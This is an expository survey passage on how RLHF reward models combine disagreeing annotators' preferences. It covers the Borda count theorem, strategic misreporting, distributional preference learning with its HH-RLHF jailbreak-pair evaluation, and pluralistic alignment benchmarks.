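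The gain from voting suggests that most comparisons probably had a favorite. Agreement would be 72% if every comparison split people 83 to 17, or if people were unanimous on 44% of comparisons and evenly divided on the rest. If researchers judge like annotators, the majority of three should match a researcher about 78% of the time in the first case. In the second case it would still match 72% of the time, because voting doesn't help when people are evenly divided. The actual figure of 77% is much closer to the first case. The minority could still have been people with stable, different tastes, or people who would have changed their minds the next day.

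*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, which followed a much wider range of requests. The researchers chose annotators partly for their ability to spot sensitive prompts and partly for their agreement with the researchers themselves. Each annotator ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt, so a single ranking could yield up to 36 comparisons, all reflecting one person's taste.

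The annotators who supplied the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, hired without the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time, so screening doesn't seem to explain the agreement. The researchers divided their annotators into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of the group left out with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the annotators they were trained on. The small drop suggests the models had mostly learned preferences the annotators shared, but it doesn't show how well they would predict the choices of people unlike these annotators.

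In a section titled "Who are we aligning to?", Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that InstructGPT was aligned to the preferences of a set of contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, along with those of the researchers who wrote the instructions and the customers who wrote the prompts. They say that the average annotator's preference may be the wrong target, for example when a text affects a minority group, whose members' views might deserve more weight. They also suggest training models that can adopt the preferences of different groups. InstructGPT implemented neither idea, but a year later Fleisig, Abebe and Klein built a system based on the first for toxic comments.

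In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues largely let annotators decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, an approach close to descriptive annotation. The annotators chatted with a model and chose between two responses at each turn. Bai and colleagues guessed that people who wrote well would also judge well, so they checked samples of the annotators' writing and didn't filter them by agreement.

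Afterwards, the researchers judged about 320 comparisons themselves and matched the annotators about 63% of the time, which they call poor. But if annotators are free to use their own idea of helpfulness, disagreeing with a researcher doesn't mean they made a mistake. The largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the annotators did, even though it was trained to predict the annotators' choices. A likely reason is that a model fitted to many people's choices learns the more common answer and leaves out individual mistakes, just as a vote of three improves on a single label.

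Annotators in this project could also say how strongly they preferred a response. Bai and colleagues dropped the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally. If seven of ten people prefer A, four of them only barely, and three clearly prefer B, dropping the four weak votes leaves a tie. The training data therefore reflected how much people cared to some extent, although the filter's effect depends on how the weak preferences are split between the responses. Stiennon and colleagues had annotators give their confidence on a nine-point scale, but trained the reward model only on which summary each annotator preferred.

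### Every vote in the loss

Each comparison had only one label, so there was no majority vote to take. Each person's choice entered the loss separately, so RLHF reflected disagreement more faithfully than most NLP classifiers did.

Suppose $n$ annotators compare the same two responses and a share $p$ of them prefer A. Let $\Delta$ be A's score minus B's, and let $q = \sigma(\Delta)$ be the model's probability that an annotator prefers A. Adding up the Bradley–Terry loss over all the votes gives

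$$-np \log q - n(1-p)\log(1-q) = n\,\big[-p \log q - (1-p)\log(1-q)\big]$$

The expression in brackets is the soft-label loss, so training a Bradley–Terry model on every vote is already soft-label training on pairs. The only restriction is that each probability must come from the difference between two scores.

As with any soft label, the loss is lowest when $q = p$, which here means a gap of $\Delta = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$:

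| Share preferring A | Best-fitting gap, every vote in the loss | Best-fitting gap, majority label only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 51% | 0.04 | No limit |
| 70% | 0.85 | No limit |
| 90% | 2.20 | No limit |
| 99% | 4.60 | No limit |

In practice, reward model scores also reflected the splits between annotators, at least on average. Bai and colleagues grouped held-out comparisons by score gap, $\Delta$, and checked how often the annotator had chosen the higher-scoring response. For a model trained only on helpfulness, the results closely followed $\sigma(\Delta)$, so at a gap of 0.85, annotators chose the higher-scoring response about 70% of the time. A model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness was slightly underconfident. This test avoids the problem that Baan and colleagues found with calibration, because it compares the model with individual votes.

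Comparisons also remove differences in how generous annotators are, which Pavlick and Kwiatkowski had to remove by rescaling people's slider ratings. Liu and colleagues point out that if the network's internal features are held fixed, fitting the reward model is a logistic regression on the difference between two responses' features, so anything that raises both scores equally cancels out. This also limits what a developer can gain by telling the model who the annotator is, because an annotator's generosity doesn't help predict their choice, though a preference for long answers does.

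What the gap loses is how much people care. Consider three populations, in which each person has their own private gap between A and B and chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula:

| Population | Votes for A | Fitted gap | Average private gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone prefers A by 0.85 | 70% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 70% prefer A by 5, 30% prefer B by 5 | 70% | 0.83 | 2.0 |
| 70% prefer A by 1, 30% prefer B by 5 | 51% | 0.06 | −0.8 |

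The reward model gives nearly the same result for the first two populations. In the third, it scores A slightly higher than B, although B is better on average. That average assumes that the strength of one person's preference can be compared with another's, which is debatable. Counting choices instead doesn't avoid the issue, because it amounts to using a voting rule, which a 2023 theorem identified as the Borda count.

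The next stage of training may not preserve even the 70/30 split. Suppose the language model starts out equally likely to give either response. With a penalty of strength $\tau$ for moving away from the starting model, the optimal odds of giving A over B are $e^{\Delta/\tau}$, where $\Delta$ is A's reward minus B's. If $\tau$ is 1, the odds are seven to three, the same as the votes. Stiennon and colleagues used 0.05 in their main runs, which gives odds of about 23 million to one. Real training doesn't reach that optimum, but it pushes the model towards giving the majority's answer nearly every time.

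### One AI system, many humans

Some safety researchers were already thinking about people who want different things from the same system. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, assess 29 research directions by how they might reduce the risk of human extinction. They treat the use of AI as delegation and classify it by the number of humans and AI systems involved. Single/single delegation involves one human and one system, multi/single involves several humans and one system, and single/multi and multi/multi involve several systems.

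Most technical safety research had focused on the single/single case, and Critch and Krueger argue that this case won't last. Once one person can direct a powerful system, outsiders will want some control over it, its creators may disagree about how to use it, and selling copies will be profitable. Rivals will try to build their own.

RLHF is hard to classify in this scheme. When forty contractors and a company train one model, the arrangement looks like multi/single delegation. But Critch and Krueger count an institution as a single human if it is united enough to be modelled as one, and they leave open when that is reasonable. Stiennon and colleagues tried to create that unity by training annotators to share the researchers' standard. Bai and colleagues mostly did not train theirs this way, but they still fitted a single score to the annotators' judgments.

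Critch and Krueger's case for serving several people at once is mainly about power. If rivals can't share control of a system, each has a reason to rush to build its own. A system that took in the beliefs and values of multiple users could reduce that pressure. Joint control might also make the system safer. Each of two groups may be willing to take some risk with everyone's lives to advance its own agenda, but neither has much reason to accept risks that advance the other's. Critch and Krueger acknowledge that shared control can lead to groupthink or leave nobody feeling responsible.

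This argument for shared control is about states, companies and other groups that can state their own views and bargain over them, and it doesn't involve predicting a distribution of judgments. Critch and Krueger also avoid much of the disagreement that NLP researchers were studying, such as whether a comment is offensive. They concentrate on extinction partly because nearly everyone agrees that it would be bad, whereas people's preferences in general are "not in universal agreement".

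### Games with several principals

A month later, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) formalized the problem of one machine serving many people in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*. In an ordinary assistance game, a robot acts for one human, called the principal, and must learn what that person wants. Christiano and colleagues had described their own method as a special case of this game in which the human can only state preferences. Fickinger and colleagues gave the robot $N$ humans, whose interests may differ widely.

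They analyzed a version in which the options are like the arms of a slot machine. The humans first pull arms themselves, which reveals their preferences. The robot then tries to choose the arm $a$ that maximizes the total payoff,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} u_i(a)$$

where $u_i(a)$ is what person $i$ gets from it. Suppose two people each get 1 from the first arm and nothing from the second, while a third person gets nothing from the first and 3 from the second. A robot that knew this would choose the second arm, which yields 3 in total against 2. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the three people's votes would favor the first arm by a gap of log 2, or 0.69.

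Using strength of preference gives people a reason to exaggerate. Results in social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, suggest that this is hard to avoid. Gibbard showed, roughly, that any procedure for choosing among more than two outcomes either lets one person dictate the result or sometimes rewards strategic behavior. In Fickinger and colleagues' partial remedy, people who want to mislead the robot have to pull arms they don't like and accept the lower payoff. In a follow-up that December with the same main title, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) described a way of inferring preferences that avoids the limits set by Gibbard's theorem. It has no dictator and allows more than two outcomes, and honesty is each person's best strategy whatever the others do.

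Annotation projects screen for carelessness, but strategic behavior is a different problem. A contractor comparing summaries of strangers' Reddit posts has little to gain by lying, but a political group whose feedback shapes a popular chatbot might have a lot to gain. Its members could give careful, consistent and misleading answers that no attention check would catch.

In these games, the robot infers what each person wants and then adds up the payoffs. It doesn't predict a distribution of judgments either. Its estimates hold more information than a distribution would, because they record who wants what, but that information is lost once the robot chooses. The most similar NLP method is the annotator-level model, though Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues combined its predictions by vote instead of adding them up.

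### Predicting individuals, then combining them

Bakker and colleagues (2022) built something similar with a 70-billion-parameter language model in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*. They asked people for written opinions on thousands of moral and political questions, such as whether to raise taxes on the rich, then trained the model to write statements that a group with mixed opinions would approve of. Participants rated candidate statements, and the researchers used the ratings to predict each person's preferences. They combined these predictions using a welfare function, which turns several people's expected approval into one score.

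The rule for combining people's ratings can decide which statement is chosen. Suppose three people's predicted ratings are 7, 7 and 1 for one statement, and 4.5 each for another. The first statement wins on average rating, 5 to 4.5, but the second wins if only the least satisfied person's rating counts. An ordinary reward model also combines people's preferences, but its developers never have to choose a rule for doing so.

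More than 70% of the time, people preferred the resulting statements to those of language models that had only been prompted. The statements also did significantly better than those of a similarly trained model without the final step of ranking candidates, so the ranking accounted for some of the improvement. In another test, the researchers secretly left out some group members' opinions when producing a statement. Those members were more likely to dissent from it, which is good evidence that the system was responding to particular people's opinions and not just writing bland statements that anyone would accept.

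This system modelled individual annotators as part of training a language model, a year before the hidden context result. It isn't a distributional reward model in the sense used here, because it serves a known group and predicts its members' approval, whereas the developer of a public chatbot needs to know how opinion is spread among people who have never given feedback.

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) lists the diversity of the people giving feedback among RLHF's unsolved problems. Its 32 authors include Krueger, who co-wrote ARCHES; Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who worked on both papers about games with several principals; and Anand Siththaranjan, who took up the problem of hidden context later that year.

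## The hidden context result of 2023

A reward model fitted to many people's choices combines them by some rule, even if its developers never pick one. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) showed in *Distributional Preference Learning* that under idealized conditions this rule is the Borda count, an 18th-century voting method. They also proposed reward models that output a distribution over scores for each response, and tested them on the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons that Bai and colleagues had collected at Anthropic.

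### Income and the Pell Grant

The paper's main example is an imaginary chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. Its developer asks customers which responses they find more helpful. Some responses mention the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, but most customers come from richer families and would rather read about something else.

Suppose a chatbot can include information about a college grant in its response. The information is worth −1 to the 80% of users who find it a slight nuisance and +10 to the 20% who need it to pay for college. The average benefit per user is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2. But annotators only say which response they prefer. The version with the information wins 20% of comparisons, so including it lowers the learned score by log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. Reinforcement learning then teaches the chatbot to leave the grant out, and would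 do so even if the information were worth +1,000 to the poorer students.

Income affects these choices, but the reward model receives only the prompt and the response. Siththaranjan and colleagues call any such factor hidden context. In their notation, $u(a, z)$ is what response $a$ is worth to someone in context $z$, which here means rich or poor. People choose whichever response is worth more to them and flip a coin if the two are equal. The share of choices that favor $a$ over $b$ is then

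$$p(a, b) = P_z\big(u(a,z) > u(b,z)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P_z\big(u(a,z) = u(b,z)\big)$$

where the probability is over the contexts that annotators might be in.

Under this definition, hidden context could be who the annotator is, the day of the week, or whether the instructions asked for the more helpful or the more harmless response. It could even be random error in the annotator's judgment. If every response gets its own Gaussian error, the formula becomes Thurstone's model. One annotator's wavering and a firm disagreement between two annotators therefore both count as hidden context. NLP researchers had spent years trying to tell those cases apart, and the concept doesn't help with that, but it allows one theorem to cover all of them.

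### The Borda count theorem

In an election under Borda's rule, each voter ranks the candidates and gives each one a point for every rival ranked below it. The candidate with the most points wins. For a set of $m$ responses, the equivalent is how often annotators prefer a response to another one picked at random from the set:

$$\text{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{b} p(a, b)$$

The sum includes $a$ itself, which counts as a tie, so $p(a,a)$ is one half.

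The theorem assumes that annotators compare every pair equally often, that data is unlimited, and that the reward model can give each response any score. Under those conditions, the Bradley–Terry model scores $a$ above $b$ exactly when $a$ has the higher Borda count.

The proof is short in the version that Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey. At the scores that minimize the loss, a small change in any one score makes no difference, so the slope of the loss with respect to $r(a)$ is zero. Written out, this condition is

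$$\sum_{b} \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big) = \sum_{b} p(a, b)$$

The left side is the total win rate that the reward model predicts for $a$ against all the responses. The right side is its actual total, which is $m$ times its Borda count. A response with score $t$ would get a predicted total of $f(t) = \sum_b \sigma(t - r(b))$. This function is the same for every response and always rises with $t$. Since $f(r(a)) = m\,\text{BC}(a)$, a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove the theorem by contradiction instead. They also allow a small penalty on large scores, which guarantees that a best fit exists.

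### A winner that loses to its rival

Suppose 60% of people rank three responses in the order A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of its rivals by 60% to 40%. But its Borda count is (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6)/3 = 0.57, while B's is (0.4 + 0.5 + 1)/3 = 0.63 and C's is 0.30. B therefore gets the highest learned score. If A's score is 0, the best-fitting scores for B and C are 0.31 and −1.24, which give these predictions:

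| Comparison | Actual share preferring the first | Reward model's prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

The prediction for A against B is on the wrong side of 50%, and more data would not correct it. The reward model gets A's total right, since 42 + 78 equals 60 + 60, but it has only one score per response, which is enough to match the votes on a single pair but not on all three comparisons at once.

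Social choice theorists call an option that beats every other head-to-head a Condorcet winner, and they have long known that Borda can fail to select it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that RLHF may leave majorities dissatisfied for this reason. In this example, though, B is a reasonable choice because everyone ranks it first or second, whereas 40% of people rank A last. Halpern and colleagues say that Borda favors broadly acceptable options over divisive ones but may reward blandness.

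Whether A or B scores higher also depends on C. If annotators had never compared C with anything, A would score higher than B by log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. B scores higher than A only if C makes up more than a fifth of the responses that annotators see. Those responses usually come from a language model, so the ranking can depend on how often that model generates C. Adding a few paraphrases of A and B to the dataset could reverse the ranking even if annotators' preferences stayed the same.

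The rule also changes if developers take a majority vote on each pair before they train the reward model. Halpern and colleagues point out that this turns Borda into the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many head-to-head contests they win. A wins two contests, B one and C none, so A now gets the highest score. Replacing votes with gold labels looked like data cleaning in NLP, but in a reward model it can change the voting rule.

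Developers could also choose a rule deliberately. Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest training a model to predict $p(a,b)$ for each pair and then applying a rule. Copeland would work, because it needs only the share of people who prefer each option in each pair. Counting first choices would not work, because those shares don't determine how many people rank each option first. Suppose two people rank the options B, A, C and C, A, B, while another two rank them A, B, C and C, B, A. Both groups split evenly on every pair, but only the second group includes someone who ranks A first.

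### An old result in a new setting

The mathematics predates 2023. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation between predicted and actual wins to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo in 1929, and note that Bradley, Terry and others rediscovered it. Those writers assumed that the choices actually followed a Bradley–Terry model. *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking* (Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues, 2009), published in a social choice journal, came closest to the 2023 theorem. Sports statisticians also knew a version. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* calls it a "familiar result" that the model ranks teams by their won–lost records if they all play each other equally often. Siththaranjan and colleagues credit a 2014 paper with similar results. They added the hidden context by applying the result to data from people who want different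 things, and worked out what it means for RLHF.

The assumptions also differ greatly from practice, where annotators compare a tiny fraction of the possible responses and a neural network can't set each score independently of the others. This limit on the scores can undo some of Borda's better properties. If everyone prefers one response to another, Borda always ranks the preferred response higher. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) showed that reward models can break this rule when the score has to be a linear function of a response's features. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) extended the finding to polynomials of any fixed degree and to some small neural networks.

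The failure arises because one set of parameters has to fit every comparison. Comparisons that are common, or that involve large differences in features, have the most influence on those parameters. A unanimous preference between two similar responses may have too little influence, so the model ranks them wrongly. If the voters are principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness, as Hollender and Kraiczy treat them, a response could score higher than another despite being both less helpful and more toxic. They proved that this can happen by constructing special cases, so it isn't clear how often it happens in real reward models.

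### When scores match the average benefit

Many people would want a reward model to rank responses by their average value to users. If annotators could state that value as a number, ordinary least-squares regression would recover the average, whatever the hidden context. Comparisons between responses recover the ranking by average value only in some cases.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove one of them. A response's value to a given person can differ from its average value. If these differences are independent across responses and all follow the same distribution, which can be Gaussian or nearly any other ordinary shape, the learned scores rank the responses by average value. This condition holds when annotators' opinions vary equally on every response. It fails in the Pell Grant example, because opinions vary widely on the response that mentions the grant and hardly at all on the one that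 doesn't.

The trouble with the Pell Grant might seem to be that the majority prefers the response with the lower average value. But learned scores can be wrong even when the majority is right about every pair:

| Response | Value to annotators | Average value | Borda count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 to 60%, 0 to 40% | 6 | 0.57 |
| B | 3 to 90%, 1 to 10% | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| C | 2 to everyone | 2 | 0.33 |

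Here the people who value B at 1 are among those who value A at 0. A beats both B and C with 60% of the votes, and B beats C with 90%, so all three majorities favor the response with the higher average value. The reward model still ranks B first, although A's average value is more than twice B's.

A response's Borda count equals its average percentile in each person's ranking. A percentile reflects only how many other responses someone likes less, whereas average value reflects how much they gain. A poor student who badly needs to know about the Pell Grant can only give top rank to a response that mentions it, the same rank it gets from someone who mildly prefers it. Siththaranjan and colleagues don't think this is always bad, since a chatbot that catered to whoever had the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

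No training method that sees only the votes can solve the problem in general. Suppose response A is worth 0 to everyone. In one population, B is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the rest, so its average value is 1. In another, B is worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest, so its average value is −1. Both populations split their votes evenly between A and B, so the method has to give the same answer for both, and it will be wrong about one of them.

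This argument assumes that people always pick the response they value more. If they choose with some randomness, as in the Bradley–Terry model, votes split more evenly when two responses are close in value, so the votes carry a little information about strength of preference. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much this helps. In their model, each response has a value between 0 and 1 to each person, and a person prefers one response to another with probability $\sigma(\beta \times \text{difference in value})$. When each person makes only one comparison, every training method has some population on which the best available average value exceeds what the method achieves by a factor of at least about $\beta/2$. If $\beta$ is 5, people pick a response worth 1 over a response worth 0 about 99% of the time, and the factor is about 2.5. For large $\beta$,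 Borda's worst-case factor is at least about twice that minimum. Typical losses could be much smaller than these worst cases.

Asking each annotator for a second comparison would help. Halpern and colleagues review work showing that, under certain assumptions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to identify the population's mix of preferences. Developers can use the second comparison only if they know which answers came from the same person. In 2021, Prabhakaran and colleagues had asked dataset creators to publish this information.

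### A reason to misreport

The link to Borda also means that annotators may gain by lying. In the example with three responses, B wins although 60% of people prefer A. Some of A's supporters could falsely claim to prefer C to B while answering truthfully about A. If just over a third of them do so, B's share against C falls from 100% to below 80%, its Borda count drops below A's, and A gets the highest score.

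Critics raised the same problem in Borda's own day. His reputed reply, "My scheme is intended only for honest men!", appears in Shah and Micha's lecture slides on voting.

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) found that two existing methods that estimate each annotator's preferences separately and then combine them reward misreporting. In the worst case for one of them, a single strategic annotator among many can make the result almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody really cares about. But they proved that any method that never rewards lying can do $k$ times worse than the best possible policy, where $k$ is the number of annotators. Their compromise uses the median of the annotators' estimated preferences, which limits how far one person can move the result. Under some further assumptions,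 annotators gain little by lying.

The practical importance of this is harder to judge. An annotator who wanted to exploit the rule would have to guess how others will vote. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that the incentive exists but did not look for annotators acting on it.

### Learning a distribution of scores

Since comparisons can't always reveal the average, Siththaranjan and colleagues pursued the more modest goal of detecting where hidden context matters. In their method, distributional preference learning, the reward model outputs a distribution instead of a single score. This distribution is meant to cover what a response is worth across all the hidden contexts.

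In the first of their two variants, the reward model outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$ for each response. If the annotator prefers $a$ to $b$, the loss is

$$-\log \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2 + s_b^2}}\right)$$

This is the negative logarithm of Thurstone's formula, with a neural network supplying the means and standard deviations. If $a$ has a mean of 1 and $b$ a mean of 0, and both have a standard deviation of 0.5, the predicted chance that an annotator prefers $a$ is 92%. If both standard deviations are 2, it is 64%.

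The second variant, which they call categorical, replaces the bell curve with ten evenly spaced scores from 0 to 1. For each response, the network assigns a probability to each score. To predict how often annotators will prefer $a$ to $b$, the model adds up the probability of every combination in which $a$ has the higher score, plus half the probability of a tie. If $a$ is certain to score 5/9, while $b$ has a 60% chance of scoring 1 and a 40% chance of scoring 0, the model predicts that 60% of annotators will prefer $b$. Unlike a Gaussian, this distribution can have two peaks, like the ones Pavlick and Kwiatkowski had found in people's judgments of sentence pairs. Siththaranjan and colleagues also added a small bonus for spreading out the probability, to keep training stable.

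Neither variant is designed to measure epistemic uncertainty, so the distributions should stay wide wherever people's choices conflict, even with unlimited comparisons. This makes the method closer to NLP work on disagreement than to most of the error bars that RLHF researchers had put on rewards. But it doesn't record who holds which view, so it resembles a soft label more than an annotator-level model. Later researchers took up the statistical question of whether comparisons are enough to determine the spreads.

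Both losses also treat the scores of the two responses as independent draws, although in the theory one annotator in one context judges both. Suppose two responses mention the Pell Grant and the second is slightly clearer. Rich and poor students disagree about how useful either response is, but they could all prefer the second. A Gaussian model with the correct wide spread for each response would predict a nearly even split. To fit the unanimous votes, it would have to make the spreads too narrow or the means too far apart.

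The researchers first tried the method on synthetic data, with options numbered from 0 to 1. All annotators value an option below 0.8 at its own number. Half of them value an option $a$ of 0.8 or more at $2a$ and the rest value it at 0, so its average value is still $a$. As the theorem predicts, ordinary preference learning closely followed the Borda count, which ranks the option numbered 1, the best on average, no higher than the option numbered 0.45. The new models gave wide distributions to the options above 0.8 and narrow ones to the rest.

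### Measuring hidden context and avoiding it

To summarize a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues borrow $r^2$ from regression, where it measures how much of the variation a model explains:

$$r^2 = \frac{\text{Var}[\mu_a]}{\text{Var}[\mu_a] + \text{E}[s_a^2]}$$

The numerator is the variance of the mean scores across responses, and $\text{E}[s_a^2]$ is the average variance within each response's score distribution. An $r^2$ near 1 means the response itself accounts for nearly all the variation in scores. They interpret $1 - r^2$ as the share due to hidden context.

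The measure has a weakness when a dataset contains many prompts. Suppose there are two prompts with two responses each, the mean scores are 0 and 1 for both prompts, and every standard deviation is 0.5. Then $r^2$ is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5. Annotators only compare responses to the same prompt, so adding 10 to both scores for the second prompt would leave every prediction unchanged but raise $r^2$ to 0.99. A network is unlikely to shift its scores that much, but the loss does little to stop smaller shifts.

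For choosing between responses, the researchers suggest caution. Instead of the mean, a developer can use a low quantile of the distribution, such as the score that a response has only a 1% chance of falling below. For a Gaussian, this is about $\mu - 2.33s$:

| Response | Mean | Standard deviation | 1% quantile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Divisive | 2.0 | 1.0 | −0.33 |
| Safe | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.30 |

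The model expects annotators to prefer the divisive response 83% of the time, but the cautious rule picks the safe one.

This rule doesn't help the students in the Pell Grant example. The information is worth −1 to most users and +10 to the rest, so even if the reward model learned the true distribution, the 1% quantile would be −1. Leaving the information out is worth 0 to everyone, so the cautious rule leaves it out, whereas a rule based on the true average would include it. The cautious rule protects people whom a response would harm, but not people who would miss a benefit without it. A wide distribution could still prompt a developer to look into who wants the information and why, and Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend that kind of inspection.

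### The test on helpful and harmless data

The main experiment used HH-RLHF, the public dataset from Bai and colleagues' project. Annotators chose the more helpful response in one part and the less harmful one in the other. When a reward model is trained on both parts together, its input doesn't include which objective the annotator was following, so the objective is hidden context.

At first the objective wasn't hidden very well, because the reward models could usually infer it from the conversation. The researchers therefore picked half of the comparisons at random and had GPT-3.5 relabel them by the opposite objective. When given the same objective as the human annotator, GPT-3.5 made the same choice 63% of the time. Bai and colleagues had agreed with their own annotators about as often, but they considered that rate poor.

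Siththaranjan and colleagues then trained reward models based on Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters. These are the $r^2$ values:

| Training data | Mean and variance | Categorical |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Helpfulness labels only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness labels only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

In both variants, $r^2$ is lowest when the two objectives are mixed, as it should be if the method detects hidden context. But an $r^2$ of 0.53 corresponds to mixed objectives in one column and a single objective in the other, so a developer with only one dataset and no comparison couldn't tell from $r^2$ alone whether the data had hidden context. The bonus for spreading out probability may be one reason the categorical values are lower.

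The second test concerned jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The researchers took 187 pairs of existing chatbot responses, one safe and one jailbroken, and counted how often each reward model scored the jailbroken one higher. They also checked, on held-out comparisons from the helpfulness data, how often the reward models agreed with annotators about which response was more helpful.

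| Reward model | Training data | Prefers jailbroken answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, using the mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, using the 1% quantile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, using the mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
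| Categorical, using the 1% quantile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The standard model trained on both kinds of label preferred the jailbroken answer in 47 of the 187 pairs, about a quarter. Siththaranjan and colleagues attribute this to Borda-style averaging, in which an answer's helpfulness can outweigh its harm. The cautious categorical model roughly halved the number to 25, but its accuracy on helpfulness was two percentage points lower. Both new models did worse than the standard one when they used the mean, so the improvement came from the caution and not from learning a distribution as such. The cautious mean-and-variance model preferred the jailbroken answer in 38 pairs, only nine fewer than the standard model, and that difference could be chance.

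In one pair, the standard model scored the jailbroken answer higher. The mean-and-variance model also gave that answer the higher mean, but with a much wider spread, so the jailbroken answer's 1% quantile was below the safe answer's. We would expect this if the model had learned that people judging helpfulness and people judging harm would disagree about the answer. A developer who knew which objective each label was based on could train two reward models and combine them explicitly. The distributional method is meant for cases where nobody recorded the objective, or where annotators read the same instructions differently.

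The researchers only scored existing answers. They didn't train a language model with any of these reward models, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model trained to maximize the cautious score would learn to produce responses that exploit it.

The experiment also didn't test disagreement between people, because its hidden variable was the labelling objective rather than the annotator's identity. The paper does mention differences between people: its Pell Grant example is about users with different needs, and it cites Fleisig, Abebe and Klein's model of annotators who disagree about toxic comments. But in the experiment, the researchers knew the hidden variable, gave it two sharply opposed values and made sure that each applied to half of the data. Differences between annotators with the same instructions are usually subtler and mixed with carelessness and indecision. A method that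 missed these differences entirely could have produced much the same results. The researchers left it to others to test the method on comparisons that several annotators had labelled.

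## Reward models trained on individual annotators' judgments, from 2024

The test that Siththaranjan and colleagues left to others requires comparisons that several people have judged separately, and some idea of what a language model should do when those people disagree. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) worked on the second requirement in *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, where they defined three ways for a language model to be pluralistic, meaning able to represent a diverse set of human values and perspectives.

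### Three kinds of pluralism

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether 16-year-olds should be allowed to vote, in a country where 30% of adults would answer yes and 70% no. An Overton pluralistic model gives both answers, and any other reasonable ones, in a single response. (The Overton window is the range of views the public finds acceptable.) A steerably pluralistic model gives the answer that fits a specified perspective, such as that of a particular party. A distributionally pluralistic model gives one answer at a time, and over many runs it answers yes 30% of the time.

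Overton pluralism helps with advice, but someone has to decide which answers are reasonable, and listing fringe views next to mainstream ones can create a false balance. Distributional pluralism suits researchers who want to simulate a survey. However, a model that copies a population will also copy its harmful opinions in proportion, and few companies would want a customer support bot that varies its answers at random.

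Sorensen and colleagues suspected that existing training methods reduce distributional pluralism. They compared models' answers with people's answers to an international opinion survey and a personality questionnaire, before and after the models' developers had trained them to follow instructions or please annotators. These are the Jensen–Shannon distances, where lower means closer to people:

| Model | US survey answers, before | After | Personality answers, before | After |
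| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Gemma, 7 billion parameters | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| GPT-3 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

The trained models' answers were further from people's in every case except GPT-3 on the personality questions. That comparison is hard to interpret because OpenAI had by then replaced the original GPT-3 models. Trained models tend to put most of their probability on a few answers, as one would expect from RLHF with a weak penalty, which favors the majority's answer. But the trained group also includes models that developers fine-tuned in other ways, so reward models may not be the only cause.

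A distributionally pluralistic language model varies its answers to match a population, while a distributional reward model predicts how annotators' scores for a given response will spread. The reward model does not specify how often a language model should give that response. Suppose it correctly predicts that 70% of people like the answer "no" and 30% dislike it. A developer who trains a chatbot on the average score will still get one that nearly always answers "no". A language model can also match a population without any reward model, and the untrained models in the table came closer to doing so.

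### Juries for language models

Sorensen and colleagues also proposed new kinds of benchmark, including one they call jury-pluralistic. It extends Jury Learning, whose lead author, Mitchell Gordon, also worked on the Roadmap. A jury-pluralistic benchmark measures how much each member of a chosen jury would like a language model's response, then combines their ratings with an explicit welfare function. One family of such functions, which Bakker and colleagues had used in 2022, is

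$$w_\alpha = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i^{\,1-\alpha}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}$$

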